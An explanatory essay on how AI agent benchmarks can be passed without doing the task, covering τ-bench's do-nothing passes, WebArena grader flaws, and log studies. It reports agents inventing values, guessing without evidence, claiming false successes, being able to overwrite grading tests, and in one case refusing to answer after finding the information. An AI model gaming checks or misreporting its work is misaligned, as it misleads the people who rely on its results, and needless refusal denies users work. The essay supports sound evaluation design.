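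Twenty items concern outcome validity, and which ones apply depends on the type of grader. For a grader that searches a reply for the answer key, the items check whether it correctly handles a "not" in front of the key, and whether an agent could pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer. For a grader that compares final states, they check whether the reference covers every acceptable result, whether the grader detects unwanted changes elsewhere, and whether an agent could pass by making a trivial change.

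The last 13 items concern reporting, such as whether the designers publish measures of statistical uncertainty and the score of a trivial agent.

Zhu and colleagues then scored ten benchmarks. The table shows how many items each benchmark failed and, where they measured a new error, how large it was.

| Benchmark | Subject | Task items failed | Outcome items failed | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
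| WebArena | Websites | 6 | 5 | Scores up to 5.2% too high |
| τ-bench | Customer service | 0 | 4 | Doing nothing passes 38% of airline tasks |
| KernelBench | Code for graphics chips | 2 | 3 | Scores 31 points too high |
| SWE-Lancer | Freelance programming | 2 | 2 | A score of 100% is possible with no task solved |
| BIRD | Database queries | 4 | 2 | – |
| OSWorld | Desktop computer use | 2 | 1 | Scores 28 points too low on browser tasks |
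| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 0 | 1 | – |
| GAIA | General questions | 4 | 0 | – |
| MLE-bench | Machine learning | 1 | 0 | – |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 0 | 0 | – |

Seven benchmarks failed at least one task item, seven failed at least one outcome item, and none satisfied every reporting item. Zhu and colleagues describe task faults as shortcuts or impossible tasks, but those task failures also include much milder problems. MLE-bench failed a task item only because its prompt doesn't state the versions of Python and other tools. SWE-Lancer's fault is far more serious, because agents could overwrite the tests that graded them.

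Some of Zhu and colleagues' scores are also debatable. They credit GAIA with answers too complex to guess, but its question about the spreadsheet of land plots needs only a yes or no. They also credit it with an environment that doesn't change, although its agents search the live web. In their main text, they criticise WebArena's designers for using a language model as a judge without checking its accuracy, but in their score sheet they credit the designers with checking it.

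The item on trivial agents may be the most useful. Only the GAIA paper had reported a score for one, obtained by typing each question into a search engine. Running a trivial agent on τ-bench exposes that benchmark's largest fault.

Even people who study these faults can miss them in their own work. Zhu and several colleagues had earlier built CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in websites. One of its checks looked for a certain command in a log without confirming that the command had run. This flaw raised scores by 32.5%, and the team found it only when they applied the checklist.

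### An agent that does nothing

The airline part of τ-bench has 50 tasks. In some of them, the customer asks for something the airline's policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the booking, check the ticket type, and refuse, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one.

The τ-bench grader checks only the final database and any required text in the agent's messages. A refusal task like this one has no required text, so any run that leaves the database unchanged gets full marks. The table applies this rule to five ways of handling the refund request.

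| What the agent does | Final database | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the booking, reads the policy and explains why it can't give a refund | Unchanged | Pass |
| Refuses without looking anything up | Unchanged | Pass |
| Tells the customer that the refund is on its way, but doesn't issue one | Unchanged | Pass |
| Sends an empty reply | Unchanged | Pass |
| Issues the refund | Changed | Fail |

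A more careful comparison of databases wouldn't separate the first four runs, because looking up a booking doesn't change the database. A reasoned refusal differs from inaction in what the agent read and what it told the customer, and the grader checks neither. These are also the parts of the task that require orchestration, since the agent has to find the booking, identify the ticket type and apply the right rule.

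Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that stops immediately passes 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o had passed about 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which prints the entire database, passes 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks. It gains the extra passes on tasks that require a piece of text, because the grader only checks that the text appears somewhere in the output.

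Repeating the runs doesn't expose either agent. Both pass the same tasks every time, so the do-nothing agent's pass^8 on the airline tasks is also 38%.

Whether the task or the grader is at fault depends on how the task is described. If the task is to leave a non-refundable booking alone, the do-nothing agent has done it, and the task is a poor test of ability. If the task is to refuse and explain why, the agent hasn't done it, and the grader is wrong to pass it. Zhu and colleagues use τ-bench as an example of poor task validity, but in their score sheet they record the fault only under outcome validity.

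Refusal tasks are still useful, because an agent that grants every request could be expensive for an airline and these tasks catch it. They seem to catch real agents quite often. On *TAU-bench Airline*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page for the airline tasks, 13 of the 26 listed runs score below 38%, which an agent could get by doing nothing and passing 19 tasks. Three of them fall short by only one task, but the lowest, a run of DeepSeek R1, scores 10%. It passed five tasks, so it failed at least 14 of those 19. The most likely explanation is that it made changes it shouldn't have, although a crash might also count as a failure.

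The best runs on that page score 56%, or 28 tasks. An agent could have passed at most 19 of those by doing nothing, so at least nine required it to change the database correctly or give the customer specific information. The score can't show how many of the other tasks the agent actually did.

The 38% overestimate that Zhu and colleagues attribute to this fault applies only to an agent with no ability. For a working agent, the inflation depends on how often it gives up. If an agent stops before changing anything on a random fifth of the tasks, it passes 38% of those, which adds 7.6 percentage points to its score.

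### What later versions of τ-bench changed

Sierra, where Yao and colleagues developed τ-bench, released τ²-bench in June 2025 with a telecom domain that has a stricter rule for passing. According to Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, an agent passes a telecom task only if it makes all the tool calls correctly and the final state matches the goal. An agent that does nothing therefore fails any telecom task that requires a call.

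Other revisions dealt mainly with faulty tasks and answer keys. *SABER* (2025) found contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks and missing details in the retail tasks. One customer, for instance, asks to pay with "the credit card" but has several cards on file. The paper's corrected version of both domains is τ-Bench Verified.

According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known problems with their grading or instructions. *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26. Some of the discarded tasks had wrong passenger details in their answer keys, and some referred to dates in the past, which made the requested actions impossible.

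Other discarded keys violated the airline's policy, for example by requiring the agent to cancel flights that the policy doesn't let it cancel. An agent can pass such a task by breaking the rules, but fails if it correctly refuses. This is worse than the do-nothing fault, where a reasoned refusal still gets full marks.

Removing these tasks doesn't by itself stop an agent from passing by doing nothing. A do-nothing agent could score anywhere from zero to 73% on the 26 remaining tasks, depending on how many of the 19 tasks it passes are among them. A published do-nothing score for the cleaned set would show the actual figure.

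Sierra's τ³-bench, released in March 2026, corrects some of the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Many of the corrections came from outside audits such as Amazon's τ²-Bench Verified, and several came from Anthropic. According to the announcement, the changes fix wrong expected actions, remove ambiguities and tighten the criteria for passing. The announcement doesn't include a score for an agent that does nothing.

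The new version also has a banking domain, where agents have to search 698 documents for the policies they need. To resolve a disputed payment, for example, an agent might have to find the right policy, freeze the card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order. The grader checks whether the database contains the correct updates, so an agent can't pass a task like this by doing nothing.

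The best model in the announcement, GPT-5.2, passed about 25% of the banking tasks, and 40% when given the exact documents it needed. Both figures are close to or below what a do-nothing agent scored on the original airline tasks, but passing a task that requires several correct updates is much stronger evidence of orchestration.

### Wrong answers that match

Graders that compare text have similar weaknesses. WebArena asks agents to find information on websites or change something there, and on some tasks its grader only checks whether the reply contains the expected answer. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent can pass this check by copying out everything on a page. Other tasks have no answer, so the expected reply is "N/A", and the language model that grades them accepts an empty reply.

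The judge can also accept a wrong answer. One WebArena task is to find how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The correct answer is 63 minutes. An agent replied that the walk takes 45 minutes and the drive 8, without adding them up. The judge passed this answer, even though the two times total 53 minutes, so at least one of them was wrong.

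Zhu and colleagues report in their introduction that string-matching errors raised WebArena scores by 5.2%. They later give a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attribute it partly to the language-model judge, so string matching alone may account for less than 5.2%.

Graders can also fail correct work. WebArena's exact matching rejects correct answers that are worded differently. In OSWorld, many checks look for particular elements on live web pages, and 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser broke when websites changed their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points. A benchmark may be too strict on some tasks and too lenient on others, so its average score can look about right even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

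### What agents do in ordinary runs

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audit from the University of California, Berkeley, found that an agent could pass widely used graders without solving any tasks. Like the do-nothing score, this result shows only that such passes are possible. Agents may never exploit these flaws in ordinary runs, so checking how many passes depend on them requires reading the logs.

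Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in October 2025, making 21,730 runs at a cost of about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 read 1,634 of the trajectories and flag certain behaviours, including shortcuts.

Those trajectories came from three benchmarks. AssistantBench consists of time-consuming questions about the open web. In CORE-Bench, agents must reproduce published research by running its code, and in SciCode, they must program scientific calculations.

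On AssistantBench, some agents gained accuracy by guessing from common patterns instead of doing the required search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found snowfall figures for only some years of the required ten-year period but presented its result as an estimate for the whole period. In one run, o4-mini couldn't open an important review site and answered from what it called external knowledge. GPT-4.1 had to find which of three trading cards had fallen most in price, and it chose one after finding both the high and low prices for only two of them.

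The study used GPT-5 to flag runs in which the agent answered without all the evidence it needed, such as naming the nearest bar with wheelchair access without checking the access. Among runs that gave an answer, GPT-5 flagged 67.0% of the failures and 44.7% of the successes. People checked 49 of the flagged runs and agreed with 87% of the flags. If the flags were wrong equally often for failures and successes, roughly 39% of the successful runs lacked some of the evidence for their answer.

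The 39% figure suggests that a correct answer on AssistantBench is unreliable evidence that the agent completed the research. These passes were not necessarily all blind guesses, since an agent that searched properly but left one condition unchecked would also count.

The benchmark's instructions tell agents not to guess, which makes the scores even harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes followed this instruction so strictly that it declined to answer even after finding the right information, so an agent that ignored the instruction could outscore one that followed it.

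Agents still succeeded more often when they confirmed an important finding with a second source (76.7% of the time, compared with 55.3% when they didn't). Easier questions may have more sources to check, so checking may explain only part of the difference.

Agents guessed much more often than they used the answer key. In eight cases of search-time contamination, an agent on AssistantBench found the correct answer in a copy of the benchmark or in a research paper. In two of the three cases that Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail, the agent carried on without using the answer. In the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a page that listed McDonald's as the answer to a question about late-night food near a park, noted that the page came from a test for AI systems, and searched for the restaurant's opening hours to confirm the answer.

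On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code or report. DeepSeek V3 ran into errors with a script from a research paper and added invented values to the file. Gemini 2.0 Flash had to calculate a grid of values for a physics problem and returned a grid of zeros.

Agents often seem to have taken these shortcuts after an honest attempt failed. One agent had to report which of several scheduling programs used the most energy and which had the shortest waiting times. It couldn't run the full simulation, so it guessed both answers from how such methods usually behave. In roughly 40% of failed tasks across the three benchmarks, the agent met an obstacle of this kind, such as a crashing browser or a missing file.

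Kapoor and colleagues don't report how many of the made-up results passed. On SciCode, every agent solved fewer than 10% of the full tasks, so invented values can't have earned many passes there. They may have passed more often on CORE-Bench, where some questions, such as which program used the most energy, have only a few possible answers.

The study doesn't establish how common shortcuts are overall. People checked samples of flagged runs to see whether agents had followed instructions or verified their results, but not whether they had taken shortcuts. They also didn't estimate how many cases GPT-5 had missed. The models date from 2025, so newer agents may find and use more of the shortcuts a grader permits.

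Log analysis also uncovered a leak in the official τ-bench software, which includes an agent whose prompt contains worked examples. Some of those examples came from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this agent when the leak was found. They discarded the results, which were removed from the leaderboard in December 2025.

Having test examples in the prompt made the accuracy figures for these runs meaningless, and Kapoor and colleagues say they might have published inflated scores if they hadn't analysed the logs. Agents still made serious mistakes despite the leak. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer whose budget was $1,000.

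## How can a test be built so that shortcuts fail?

Log analysis finds shortcuts after agents have taken them, but designers can also look for shortcuts before publishing a benchmark. They can change one thing about the test and check whether scores change as expected. For instance, if agents do just as well without a code interpreter, the tasks don't test whether they can use one.

The table matches each shortcut with controls that expose or block it.

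| Shortcut | Control | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent answers from memory | A closed-book run, then recent or invented facts | Recent facts need constant replacement, and invented ones are less realistic | With recent facts, memory that suggests what to search for |
| The agent makes calls that add nothing | Reruns with the tool's results removed or corrupted | Extra runs | A second tool that supplies the same information |
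| One tool does the work of several | Runs with both tools, each tool alone, and neither | Four sets of runs, with repeats to reduce chance | Tasks that no agent can solve yet |
| The agent finds the answers online | Blocked pages, a frozen collection or private questions, plus log checks | A narrower web, or questions that outsiders can't check | New copies, and answers inside the collection itself |
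| A short tool list gives away the plan | Irrelevant tools in the list | Longer prompts | Poor planning with the right tools |
| The grader passes inaction or bad work | Scores for trivial agents, lists of forbidden changes, checks on required facts | Time to work out what a good result includes and excludes | Harm that nobody listed |
| The agent guesses | Answers with many possible values, and paired versions of each task | More tasks to write and run | Shortcuts that work on every version |

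### Finding out which tool a task needs

*Pixelis* (Zhou, 2026) describes a systematic way to check whether a task needs a particular tool. The agent answers questions about images and videos, and has tools to outline an object, zoom in, read text, follow an object through a video, and find the relevant part of a video.

Zhou labels each question with the tools it needs by damaging the evidence a tool would provide and checking whether the answer changes. A question needs the text reader if its answer closely matches text in the image and masking characters in that text changes the answer. It needs the tool that finds part of a video if replacing that part with a random stretch of the same length changes the answer. A question can have several labels, and Zhou fixes them all before the test.

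Zhou then removes one tool at a time and calculates its effect:

Δ(u) = m_full(D_u) − m_without_u(D_u)

Here D_u is the set of questions that need tool u. The other two terms are the agent's scores on those questions with all its tools and with every tool except u. If an agent gets 80% of the text-reading questions right with all its tools and 55% without the text reader, the effect is 25 points. The labels matter because, if only a tenth of all questions need the text reader, the same loss would lower the overall score by just 2.5 points.

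Both runs use the same model, settings and computing budget, so a drop can't come from giving the agent less time. If the agent calls the missing tool, it gets an empty reply and has to use the others. Zhou also tried degrading a tool's output instead of removing the tool, for example by adding errors to the text. The same tools mattered on the same benchmarks, but the drops were smaller.

Even removing a tool entirely lowered scores on six benchmarks by only 0.1 to 2.1 points. The largest drop came from removing the text reader on InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics. Yet Zhou counts about 84% of all the questions as needing a tool, and describes the labelled sets as ones where answers "provably require a specific tool". If the drops are averages over all questions, that would make them look smaller, but this should matter less on InfoVQA because most questions about infographics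 depend on text.

A more likely explanation is that the model can read most of the text itself. The base model scored 83.1 out of 100 on InfoVQA, apparently without tools, and the full agent scored 87.9. Masking the text shows that the answer depends on information in the image, but it doesn't show that the agent needs a tool to get that information. A test can show this only if the tool is the only source of the information, as with a private database.

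Removing one tool at a time can also understate the importance of tools that substitute for each other. If zooming in works almost as well as outlining an object, removing either one barely lowers the score, though removing both might lower it a lot. Removing every pair in turn would settle this, but with five tools there are ten pairs to test.

### Irrelevant tools and self-reported success

*PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect. Its benchmark has 99 tasks about maintaining industrial equipment, such as predicting how much longer a jet engine or battery will last. Specialists wrote the tasks, and each needs three to seven of the benchmark's 39 tools. Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, completed 80.8% of the tasks with the specialised tools and 25% without them.

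This shows that most of the tasks need at least one of the tools, but not that they need several. For 24 battery tasks, Li and colleagues also replaced the tools with a text search over reports and manuals. When requests were loosely worded, for example "Battery 5", the pass rate fell from 80.6% to 48.6%. When they gave the exact identifier, "B0005", it fell only from 91.7% to 73.6%. So one search tool could often replace 17 specialised tools, especially when the wording of the request helped it find the right report. Search was least useful for predicting remaining life, where the agent passed one of five tasks in all three runs, compared with all five using the specialised tools.

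Each PHMForge task also comes with two to four distractor tools. Removing them raised completion by 12.4 points. In 64% of the failures caused by distractors, superficial similarities misled the agent. For example, it loaded weather data whenever a request mentioned "environmental conditions". An agent given only the right tools therefore has less planning to do.

Distractors test an agent more when they resemble the right tools. *MCPAgentBench* uses both unrelated tools and tools that are easy to confuse with the right ones. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), half the distractors have the same name as another tool but belong to a different server, so an agent can't choose by name alone.

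As another control, PHMForge requires agents to calculate the error of their own predictions. When Li and colleagues dropped this requirement, apparent completion rose from 81.0% to 99.7%. But they also report a 31% rate of false successes, in which the agent claimed success although its error was three to five times the permitted limit.

If 31% of the claimed successes were false, only about 69% of the tasks really succeeded, 12 points fewer than with the requirement. The calculation may therefore have helped agents notice and correct bad predictions, as well as stopping them from claiming false successes.

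The requirement also creates a possible shortcut. An agent needs the true values to calculate its error, and one of PHMForge's tools loads them, so the agent could copy them instead of predicting anything. Letting only the grader see the true values and calculate the error would be safer.

### Should the grader read the trajectory?

Process scoring can catch failures that don't show in the final result. A grader that reads the trajectory can detect that an agent wrote a program that only reloaded a photo, or refused a refund without looking up the booking. Developers can also use process scoring to find out whether a failed run went wrong at the first step or the last.

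But process scoring can give low scores to good routes that the designer didn't foresee. In *MCPEval*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 solve automatically generated tasks and used its tool calls as the reference. They then gave ten models 676 tasks on subjects such as health, sport and finance. One score compares a model's calls with GPT-4.1's by name, parameters and order. For another, a language model judges how well the final response completes the task. The table shows both scores for four of the models, in percent.

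| Model | Match with GPT-4.1's calls | Completion, as judged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.4 | 78.5 |
| o3 | 65.2 | 94.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.0 | 67.4 |

OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-32B matched the reference about equally well, but o3's completion score was 27.5 points higher. A more flexible matching rule raised o3's match only to 71.8%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that matching measures how closely a model follows GPT-4.1's approach, not how well it uses tools, and Zheng and colleagues make the same criticism of MCPEval. A model assigns the completion score, so it may be wrong, but o3 scored above 90% in all five subject areas, so its different approaches probably worked.

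A language model acting as judge can accept sequences of tool calls that a matching rule would reject. *LiveMCP-101* (2025) gives the judge a reference sequence but tells it that the agent doesn't have to match it, so a clearly valid alternative can earn full marks.

In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues have the model o4-mini give each run six marks from 1 to 10:

- **Task completion:** whether the agent did what the user asked, and whether evidence supports its claims.
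- **Tool use:** whether it chose suitable tools, and whether it filled in their parameters correctly.
- **Planning:** whether it respected the dependencies between calls, and whether it avoided redundant calls and ran independent ones in parallel.

To give these marks, the judge reads the task, an analysis of its dependencies, the agent's answer and a summary of the trajectory.

The order of the criteria in the prompt can affect a judge's marks, so Wang and colleagues run the judge five times with the criteria in different orders and average the results. This helped only a little. Across three judge models, the average variation between scores fell from 16.8% to 15.1%. Three people also rated their agreement with the marks, where 1 meant partial and 2 full agreement, and the average rose from 1.24 to 1.43. Because they saw the marks before rating them, they may have agreed more readily than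 if they had marked the runs themselves.

The planning marks may also add little information to the marks for the result. For all 20 models in the study, the average mark for respecting dependencies was within 0.06 of the average mark for fulfilling the task, when both are converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Good planning may make agents succeed, or the judge may assume that a plan was good because the answer was. Designers could test the second explanation by hiding the final answer from the judge, or by scrambling the steps of a successful run and checking whether its planning mark falls.

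The efficiency scores are hard to interpret too. GPT-5 made 78.9 tool calls per task and Qwen3-235B made 16.4, yet they scored similarly for efficiency and parallel calls (0.339 for GPT-5 and 0.355 for Qwen3-235B). GPT-5's extra calls may all have been useful, but the scores don't show whether they were.

PHMForge provides only indirect evidence about how reliable such judges are, because its model judge rated the benchmark's tasks for realism, difficulty and correctness rather than rating agents' trajectories. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with specialists was 0.61, while the specialists' agreement with each other was 0.74 to 0.82.

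Training on a process score could also teach empty calls. If a grader gives credit for searching before answering, an empty search earns it.

### Grading facts instead of steps

A compromise is to check what the agent must find or change along the way without prescribing how it does so. In LiveMCPBench (Mo, 2025), a language model checks each run against a list of key points, which are subtasks or conditions that any successful run has to meet. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), the requirements are plain sentences such as "Agent should enable Wifi".

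*DynamicMCPBench* grades runs mainly with fixed rules. Some of its checkpoints require an effect and accept any tool on a list of those that can produce it. Others require a particular value to appear. The grader also checks the order of steps where order matters, and fails runs that include forbidden actions. A language model can then pass a failed checkpoint if the agent achieved the same effect with an unlisted tool, but it can't overturn a pass.

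For the original marathon question, such a grader could require the London race and the winning time of 2:15:41 to appear, whether the agent found them in a search extract or on a page. The agent that used the women's world record would fail the check for the winning time.

This gives agents some freedom, but perhaps not much. Of the 4,651 checkpoints that require an effect, only 15.5% accept more than one tool. For the rest, an agent that finds a better approach depends on the language model to recognise it.

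An agent can also meet each requirement separately without doing the task. *DolphinBench* (2026), a test of agents' memory, requires an email's recipient and content to be correct in the same call, so an agent can't pass by getting the recipient right in one email and the content right in another. The grader checks identifiers, numbers and dates with fixed rules, and uses a language model only when it has to interpret meaning.

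*CFAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents on construction finance, also lists changes that the agent must not make, so an agent that makes many changes in the hope that one is right will fail. This list doesn't catch an agent that does nothing when it should refuse and explain why, but the grader can also require certain text in the reply, such as the reason for refusing.

Some requirements are hard to check because the trajectory doesn't contain enough evidence. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets the judge abstain in such cases. It also warns that judgements of individual steps depend on how designers define the labels and on the judge's biases.

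Even a reliable check can't show that the agent got a value from a tool or used it in the answer. Designers still need invented data and corrupted tool results to test for that.

### Rebuilding the marathon question

These ideas can turn the marathon question into a much better test of orchestration. Imagine a country called Norvania, whose athletics federation has a website with thousands of race reports, news stories and official notices. The agent can search the site, open its pages, download the results of any race by its number, and run code. It gets this question:

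> In the race that produced Norvania's current men's marathon record, by what percentage was the women's winning time longer than the men's? Answer to two decimal places.

The records page lists the men's record as 2:08:20, from the Harbour Marathon. But according to a later notice, officials remeasured the Harbour course and found it too short, so the previous record stands. An old news story lists that previous record as 2:09:10, from the Lake Marathon.

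The Lake results file lists the start and finish times of 6,000 runners in random order. The agent runs code to find the fastest man, at 2:09:10, and the fastest woman, at 2:27:45. These times are 7,750 and 8,865 seconds, so the answer is the difference of 1,115 seconds divided by 7,750, or 14.39%.

A second version changes only the notice, which now confirms the length of the Harbour course. The Harbour record then stands. The fastest woman there ran 2:24:30, so the answer is 12.60%. An agent passes only if it answers both versions correctly in separate runs.

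An agent can't answer from memory because the designer invented the races and can generate new ones for each release. It can't answer with a single search because no page gives the percentage or both winning times. As in E-Bench, the question gives a rule for finding the race instead of naming it.

A single script fails if the model writes it before reading anything. The script could fetch the record and the matching results, but the model wouldn't know to allow for a notice about the course, or how the notice would be worded, so the script would answer 12.60% both times. A model that works in stages can read the notice and then write the rest of its code, which is good orchestration and passes the test.

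There are about 1,000 possible answers between 8% and 18%, so if all were equally likely, an agent guessing blindly would get both versions right about once in a million attempts.

An informed guess is a bigger risk. An agent could work out the percentages for both races, ignore the notice and pick one at random. It would get both versions right a quarter of the time, but would pass five such pairs in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

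The grader can also identify some errors from the wrong answer alone, without a judge to read the trajectory. If an agent answers 12.60% in the first version, it probably missed or ignored the notice. Suppose the women's national record is 2:22:05, from another race. If an agent uses this time with the Lake record, it makes the same mistake that led to 8.7% in the original question and gets exactly 10.00%.

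The designer still has to test all this. Scores should be close to zero closed-book, with search alone, and with code alone. If a strong model can find the fastest runners without code, the task doesn't test the code interpreter and the file needs more rows. People should also solve both versions, to check that failures aren't caused by an ambiguous notice.

### What the rebuilt question gives up

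The Norvanian website is easier to search than the real web because its pages don't change during the test and the designer has made sure the necessary information exists. A high score would show that an agent can plan across these tools, but not that it can find reliable sources among millions of pages. The test also gives no credit for knowing about real marathons, although that knowledge would help a real user. A live-web benchmark would have to cover these abilities.

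The planted notice could also become predictable. After training on many such questions, an agent might look for a course notice every time, without having seen any reason to. The paired versions detect an agent that always rejects the first record, but not one that has learned this routine. The designer therefore needs to vary the surprise, for example with a disqualified winner, a corrected time or two races with the same name.

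### When a control punishes good work

Some controls, such as requiring a minimum number of tool calls, would wrongly penalise an efficient agent. That rule could fail the better runs in E-Bench, where models with code requested far fewer calls and were more accurate.

Rewarding agents for making fewer calls isn't safe either. Zheng and colleagues compared calls with accuracy for 11 models on three products. Without code, models that made more calls tended to be more accurate (correlation 0.57), because those that made few calls often acted before they had enough information. With code, the relationship reversed (−0.36). The same number of calls can therefore indicate efficiency in one version of a test and carelessness in the other.

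Requiring a particular tool causes similar problems. An agent shouldn't lose marks for dividing two numbers correctly without a code interpreter, or for finding a time in a search extract without opening the page. Tests that corrupt tool results also need careful interpretation. An agent that keeps its answer after a false result may be ignoring its tools, or it may have correctly judged that the result was wrong.

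Designers can avoid most of these problems by applying the controls to tasks instead of agents. If a model can answer a question from memory in a closed-book run, they can replace the question without penalizing the agent that skipped the tools. The grader should still check that the agent completes any step that is part of the job, such as getting a customer's confirmation.
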